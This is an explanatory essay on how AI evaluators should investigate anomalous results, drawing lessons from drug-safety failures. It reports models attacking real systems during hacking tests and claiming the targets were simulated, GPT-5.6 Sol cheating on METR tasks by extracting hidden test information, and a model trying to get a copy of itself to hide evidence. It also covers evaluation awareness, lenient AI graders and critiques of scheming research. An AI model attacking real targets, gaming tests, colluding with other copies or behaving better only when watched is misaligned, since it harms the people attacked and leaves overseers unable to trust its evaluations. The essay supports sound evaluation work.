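| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Mythos 5 was by far the worst, but six of the eight models tried to deliver malicious code at least sometimes, so the problem behind the incident was not confined to one model. Because every scenario was a hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed, the percentages do not estimate how often these models would attack someone in ordinary use.

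The last column makes some of the low figures less reassuring. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but it usually said this was because the attack looked impractical. A more capable model with the same tendencies might get past the practical obstacles. Opus 4.8's figure may also be too low, because the model often ran out of working memory before the end.

The main difficulty is that the scenarios were simulated. A model that says so and then attacks is right about the simulation, and might behave differently on the real internet. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that the results it received were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. AISI had already left Astra out of the replay experiments for this reason. GPT-5.6 Sol said this in 24% of runs, and the other models in fewer than 10%.

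A model's reasoning that it is in a simulation is also poor evidence that its behaviour is benign, because Mythos 5 had called real targets simulated. AISI recommended that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says its surroundings are not real. That is sensible advice about whether to investigate, but it can't establish how often the same model would attack a real person.

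Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may also explain the lower rates for Anthropic's newer models. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer models raised it much more often. AISI could not tell whether the newer models had become safer or better at spotting tests.

Järviniemi and colleagues also acknowledged that they had studied only cybersecurity challenges, and that much of their evidence came from the suspect models' own reasoning and answers, which nobody can fully verify. They suspected that training had put too much weight on completing tasks, but they had little direct evidence because they did not know exactly how the developers had trained the models.

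### METR's review of the Anthropic incidents

Anthropic announced on 9 September that it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents. METR would get wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it. The first agreement was for eight weeks, but Anthropic said it would give METR as much time as it needed.

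METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents by the end of November 2026. It published two other reviews of Anthropic that autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on a company document dated August. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express noted in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that this assessment was separate from the investigation of the incidents.

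In that second review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. If the same happens with the incidents, readers will learn what METR concluded but may be unable to check why. Until METR publishes, Anthropic's diagnosis of its four incidents is based on its own analysis, and the closest thing to an outside test is the AISI study, which examined a different incident.

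## Methods for AI evaluators who must explain an anomalous result

Anthropic took 41 days to replace its first diagnosis of the hacking incidents. Much of the evidence that changed its view came from rerunning the models, and an evaluator can plan such reruns before any incident. The six steps below are for an AI evaluator who has an anomalous result, such as an attack on a real system or a surprisingly high score, and an innocent explanation for it. The support for these steps is mostly retrospective, because each one responds to a mistake that someone made about a drug.

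### Write the innocent explanation down with a number

Merck explained the VIGOR result by claiming that naproxen protects the heart. The general claim sounded reasonable, but to explain the result, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks, which was hard to believe. The Oxford unit that studied ezetimibe made its prediction checkable from the start by naming two trials in which the excess of cancers should reappear if it was real.

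Suppose a model has attacked a real company, and its developer thinks it did so only because it mistook the company for part of the exercise. Before rerunning the test, the developer could write down a prediction that the model will attack in at most 5% of runs once it has clear evidence that the company is real. Someone who suspects that the model is indifferent to harm might predict 40%. Ten reruns without an attack would have a probability of 60% at the 5% rate (0.95^10) and 0.6% at the 40% rate (0.6^10), which favours the innocent explanation by about 100 to 1. Three attacks in ten would favour the other explanation by about 20 to 1. Without the written prediction, the developer could cite the same three attacks in ten as evidence that the model usually stops.

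METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) advised Anthropic to make more predictions about its models' performance in advance, so that surprises would stand out. It also advised Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would have changed the conclusion if it had come out differently. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) asks developers to present the strongest counterarguments to their own safety conclusions. This is useful, but a failed prediction is harder for a developer to dismiss than a counterargument it has listed.

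### Look for support outside the anomaly

Merck's pooled comparison of rofecoxib with naproxen largely repeated the VIGOR result that the company was trying to explain, so it added little independent evidence. In AI incidents, people most easily double-count the model's own reasoning. If a model writes that its target is simulated and then attacks it, the statement is part of the anomaly, not separate evidence for an explanation. Anthropic acknowledged in its revised diagnosis that it had relied too much on such statements.

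Better evidence can come from the model's training or from its behaviour elsewhere. In a 2025 report, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, partly because they could not reliably hide their reasoning on complex tasks. METR asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the models for writing about deception in their reasoning. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

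That answer matters for any explanation based on what a model wrote, since such training can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. METR still agreed that the risk was low, largely because of the models' limited abilities.

### Change the fact that the explanation rests on

The benign explanation for raised liver enzymes in patients taking fialuridine was a hepatitis B flare. Raised enzymes in healthy volunteers tested that explanation, because people without hepatitis B can't have a flare. For rofecoxib, the benign explanation was that naproxen, the comparison drug, protected the heart, and APPROVe tested it by comparing rofecoxib with a placebo instead. AISI and Anthropic ran the same kind of test on Mythos 5 by editing the information it had about its targets and rerunning it.

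An edit needs its own control. If the evaluator adds a line to inform the model that its target is real, the line supplies a fact, but it also interrupts the model and may suggest a test. The evaluator can run a second set of reruns with an irrelevant line of the same length in the same place. If attacks become just as rare with that line, the model was not responding to the fact.

The number of reruns matters too. If an event never happens in n attempts, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is roughly 3/n. After 25 reruns without an attack, the true rate could still be as high as about 11%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 reruns without an attack.

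### Check which way the errors fall

The fialuridine investigators blamed something other than the drug in all ten cases the FDA's task force later listed. Some of those judgements were right, but the consistent pattern was a reason to look again. AISI ran a similar check on Mythos 5. It counted the model's invalid arguments and found that all of them were for the conclusion that the target was simulated.

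Evaluators can apply the check to themselves by recording every judgement call, such as excluding a run or dismissing an alarm as false. Someone who doesn't know the preferred answer then marks which calls were mistakes and which explanation each mistake favoured. If mistakes were equally likely to favour either explanation, at least nine out of ten mistakes would favour the innocent one only 1.1% of the time. The count should include only mistakes, because sound judgements ought to lean towards the truth. The same check can reveal whether evaluators are too eager to find a dangerous model.

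### Decide what stops, and until when

After VIGOR, Merck took 31 months to finish a protocol for studying the heart risk, while patients kept taking rofecoxib. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations in July before anyone had dealt with its agents' tendency to look for ways around their limits.

A rule written before an anomalous result appears would name the activity that stops, the question someone must answer and the deadline for answering it. It should also extend the pause if the deadline passes without an answer, because otherwise a developer gains by waiting.

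Most existing deadlines concern reporting. Delaney and colleagues note that California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They propose something closer to a deadline for an explanation, based on the safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. If new evidence significantly invalidates the safety case for a model used internally, they propose that the developer should submit a full update within 14 days.

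Fourteen days may be too short to find a cause. Anthropic published its first diagnosis a week after it began searching, and later had to revise it. One solution is to require an early account of the facts, set a later date for the explanation, and keep the pause until then. Pausing one kind of test usually does less harm than withdrawing a drug from people in pain, so evaluators can pause on weaker evidence than a drug regulator would need.

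### Give the transcripts to an outsider

The chairman of VIGOR's monitoring board owned Merck stock, and a Merck employee wrote the board's minutes. AISI, by contrast, gave METR the transcripts of its own incident.

An outside reviewer needs access to the records and freedom to publish. In 2025 METR found six significant and 17 minor problems in an earlier version of Anthropic's report. Its final review listed three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. But METR could not verify the company's estimates of how much computing had gone into its models, and it had interviewed only one employee to check the company's answers.

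OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone. But it warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public should not rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight (METR, 2026).

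### A worked example with three time horizons

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which a model fails half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. To estimate it for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an article from the AI news site Transformer.

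METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model submitted code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored runs that involved cheating.

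| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | What the rule assumes about those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have solved the task honestly |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Honest success was as likely as in the other runs |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given | The model could have solved the task honestly |

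Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves four honestly, fails six honestly and cheats on ten. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator drops those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the evaluator has caught all the cheating, the success rate the model would have had without cheating must lie between 20% and 70%. The 40% is right only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could solve honestly as on tasks it could not.

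That assumption is doubtful, because a model may cheat mainly when it is stuck. Drug trials have the same problem, called informative censoring, when the patients who leave may be the ones the drug is harming. Dropping the cheating runs also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

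METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks, and that it could not fully automate AI research. It based these conclusions on evidence outside the anomaly, namely other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

Both kinds of evidence have limits. OpenAI supplied the scores, and a model that cheats on one set of tests may cheat on others. The trend gives reasonable prior odds, but it would suggest an ordinary model even if this one had broken the trend. Evaluators could distinguish between the two estimates by closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks. A model with a true horizon near 11 hours should then fail most of the longest tasks, while one with a horizon near 270 hours should solve most of them. A separate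 rerun could change only the instructions, because METR thinks their wording affects how often models cheat.

METR could have published only the 11.3 hours without being accused of choosing the figure to suit a conclusion, because it came from METR's usual scoring rule. But as Transformer noted, that is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, so readers might have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was no advance. The interval of 5 to 40 hours would have made this look fairly certain, because it accounts for chance but not for the choice of scoring rule. Readers who saw only the 270 hours would have read that the model could do nearly seven working weeks of work on its own.

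Because METR published all three figures, readers can see the others when a company that wants to reassure regulators quotes the lowest as the model's ability, or an alarmed critic quotes the highest. They can also see that the largest uncertainty comes from the cheating. But policymakers can't tell what to do from estimates that differ by a factor of 24, so METR was right to add its own judgement and its reasons.

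### When newer models behave better

Merck's trials in people with memory loss looked reassuring until someone counted what happened after patients stopped taking the tablets. AI developers see a similarly reassuring result when a new model misbehaves less often in tests than the last one. Training may have made the model safer, or the model may recognise more often that it is being tested and behave well when it does.

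*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives four possible reasons for better scores when a model takes over a conversation that already contains misbehaviour. The model may be more inclined to return to good behaviour, which is what the researchers want to measure. It may also be better at seeing that the earlier actions were wrong, at noticing that it did not write them, or at spotting the test. Smaller new models sometimes outscore larger old ones, so being better at telling right actions from wrong ones is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

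Researchers have changed models' evaluation awareness to see how it affects their behavior. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to mention being tested. In some cases the model then misbehaved more in scenarios designed to tempt it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. It also raises the possibility that models misbehave in tests because researchers seem to expect it. Awareness could therefore make a model look either better or worse than it is.

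Other evidence suggests a weaker effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. The findings are compatible if recognising a test affects behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but identified one in 45% of answers when researchers asked about the purpose afterwards. The 2% figure may be too low because a model can recognise a test without writing so, and the 45% figure may be too high because a question can prompt a thought the model did not have during the task.

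Like the naproxen explanation, evaluation awareness has to be large enough to account for the difference. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test. Its observed attack rate is then:

observed rate = (1 − a) × u

where a is the share of runs in which it recognises the test and u is its attack rate in the others. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of AISI's runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 in 1%. If both models had the same u of 60%, Opus 5 must have recognised the test in 98.3% of its runs. If it did so in 90%, its rate in the remaining runs would be 10%. Most of the improvement would then be real, but the model would be ten times as dangerous as the test suggested whenever it did not recognise a test.

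*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of one leading model, because the model so often said it was being tested that the results were unreliable. Declining was honest, but publishing the results along with the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test would have given readers more information.

METR took GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating as a reassuring sign that OpenAI could also detect more dangerous tendencies. It said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. That concern is reasonable because OpenAI had reported the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

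The first point is itself a benign hypothesis and deserves the same scrutiny. The open cheating shows that OpenAI can catch cheating the model does not hide, but OpenAI would probably have seen the same cheating if the model also had tendencies that it hid well. The observation therefore does little to rule out hidden tendencies. Together, the two points could also make every result fit the same worry, unless someone writes down in advance what a truly safer model would look like. METR thinks answering this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test does not provide.

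### Graders that excuse what they read

Anthropic's wider search for incidents covered about 481 million transcripts, far more than people could read, so evaluators depend on AI models for much of the grading. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested whether such models notice bad reasoning that ends in the right answer. They took correct solutions to maths problems and spoiled the reasoning, for example by deleting an essential step or replacing the argument with a circular one, but kept the final answer correct.

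Nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. As graders, they caught between 25.2% (OpenAI's o1) and 83.4% (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5) of the flawed solutions. GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a circular answer about toy cars and trucks, and credited the student with an equation the student never wrote.

The researchers then tested whether the valid answer contributed to the leniency, using four models whose inner workings they could edit. For flawed solutions that a model had accepted, they replaced the model's internal representation of the valid answer with that of a wrong one. Every model then rejected more than half of these solutions, so the valid answer was helping to cause the leniency.

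The study covered only mathematics, so its error rates may not apply to transcripts of hacking tests. The 195 human participants did somewhat better, catching 74.5% of the flawed solutions, but they had easier problems and did little better than chance when a step was missing. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can also accept the model's own excuse.

Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, found that prior beliefs can affect an AI agent's analysis. Yang gave four agents identical data under different labels. In the medical task, the agents had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The data were 20,000 artificial patient records in which it did, and the exposure was labeled COVID-19 vaccination, "exposure X" or alcohol. Yang had already measured which of these the agents thought most likely to cause cancer.

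The agents found harm most often for the exposure they already suspected and least often for the one they thought safe. They could do so because the data could be analyzed in several ways. An analyst who adjusted for patients' age and earlier illnesses found that the exposure nearly doubled the odds of cancer. Adjusting for medical visits and medicines after the exposure weakened the result, and in some versions the exposure looked harmless or even protective. If a drug makes people ill and they therefore see a doctor more often, comparing only people with the same number of visits hides part of the harm.

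Yang points out that an analyst with good prior beliefs may reach a better answer by using them. The danger is that readers of the conclusion don't know which beliefs went into it. The evidence that agents chose analyses to suit their beliefs was clearest in the medical task and weaker in his tests on elections and military forecasts. Clearer instructions reduced the effect but did not remove it.

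These results suggest some simple precautions. Evaluators can hide the names of the model and its developer from the grader, then regrade a sample under swapped names. They can also measure how much the grader misses by giving it transcripts that contain known misbehaviour, as METR recommended for Anthropic's monitors. If a grader flags 50 bad transcripts with no false alarms, the true number of bad transcripts is about 60 if it catches 83% of them, but about 96 if it catches 52%.

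Human reviewers alone don't solve the problem. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who checked answers from an older OpenAI model that they knew was usually right. After researching online, participants became more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. In a separate study, people who read arguments for both answers judged better when the model was wrong, but not overall. Asking a reviewer to write the best case for each explanation is worth trying, though the evidence for it is modest.

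### Scheming and the apes that seemed to talk

Most of these precautions guard against a developer that excuses its own model, but evaluators can make the opposite mistake. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers do not want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

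A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Researchers were excited by such examples but did not count how often meaningful combinations would turn up by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs long and repeated a request for an orange.

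Summerfield and colleagues, who worked at AISI, argued that research on scheming relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and clear theories, and described models in language that the results did not justify. For example, a researcher suggested TaskRabbit to GPT-4 and did the browsing, because the model could not, but the widely repeated story was that GPT-4 hired a worker on the site and deceived him into solving a test meant to keep out bots. In another study, the researchers counted a model's unexpected chess moves as possible attempts to hack the game, although the model might just have played badly.

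They also proposed a control for shutdown tests. When a model is told both to finish its work and to shut down, and sometimes keeps working, this sounds like resistance to human control. The control is to give the same model an equally contradictory instruction about which dessert to recommend. If its behavior is just as inconsistent, the shutdown result may show only that contradictory instructions confuse it. The same reasoning applies to a cyber evaluation in which a model tries to break into a system after being instructed to do so.

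Some of these objections don't apply to the incidents of 2026, because the targets were real and the researchers had not invented a story to tempt the models into attacking them. AISI also counted attacks across 100 scenarios instead of relying on its one incident. Other objections still apply, because the explanations depended heavily on the models' written reasoning, and the 100 scenarios were designed to resemble an incident in which a model had misbehaved.

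Summerfield and colleagues said they wanted stronger methods for studying scheming because the risks deserved to be taken seriously. They warned that researchers who are worried about AI may overinterpret signs of bad behaviour, just as a company may overlook them. Evaluators should therefore test a benign hypothesis fairly even when they find it unwelcome. The benign explanation is sometimes correct, as it was in ezetimibe's cancer scare.

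### Where the drug analogy fails

Explanations of an AI incident are easier to test than explanations of a drug reaction, because an evaluator can restart the model from the same point hundreds of times with one fact changed, while a patient who dies of liver failure cannot repeat the trial. But reruns of one incident, like repeated blood tests on one patient, show little about how common the problem is.

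A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, but a patient's liver does not react differently because the patient is in a trial. Blinding a drug trial hides only which treatment each patient receives, while an AI evaluator would have to hide the test itself. This may become harder as models grow, whereas an ALT test does not become less reliable when the next drug is more powerful. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites evidence that larger models are better at recognising tests.

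AI evaluations also have no placebo arm. A placebo arm lets researchers estimate how many heart attacks would have happened without the drug, but a test without a model has no agent that could attack anyone. Evaluators can compare a model with older models or other developers' models, but these are active comparators with their own faults. Delaney and colleagues suggest that a developer should show that using a new model internally adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available systems. That comparison could be too reassuring if the public systems are dangerous, just as rofecoxib looked harmless beside diclofenac.

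The closest substitute for a placebo is to rerun the same model in the same situation without the suspected cause. This can show whether a false instruction or a broken test caused an attack, but not how many attacks an acceptable model would make, so evaluators have to set a limit themselves before they see the results.
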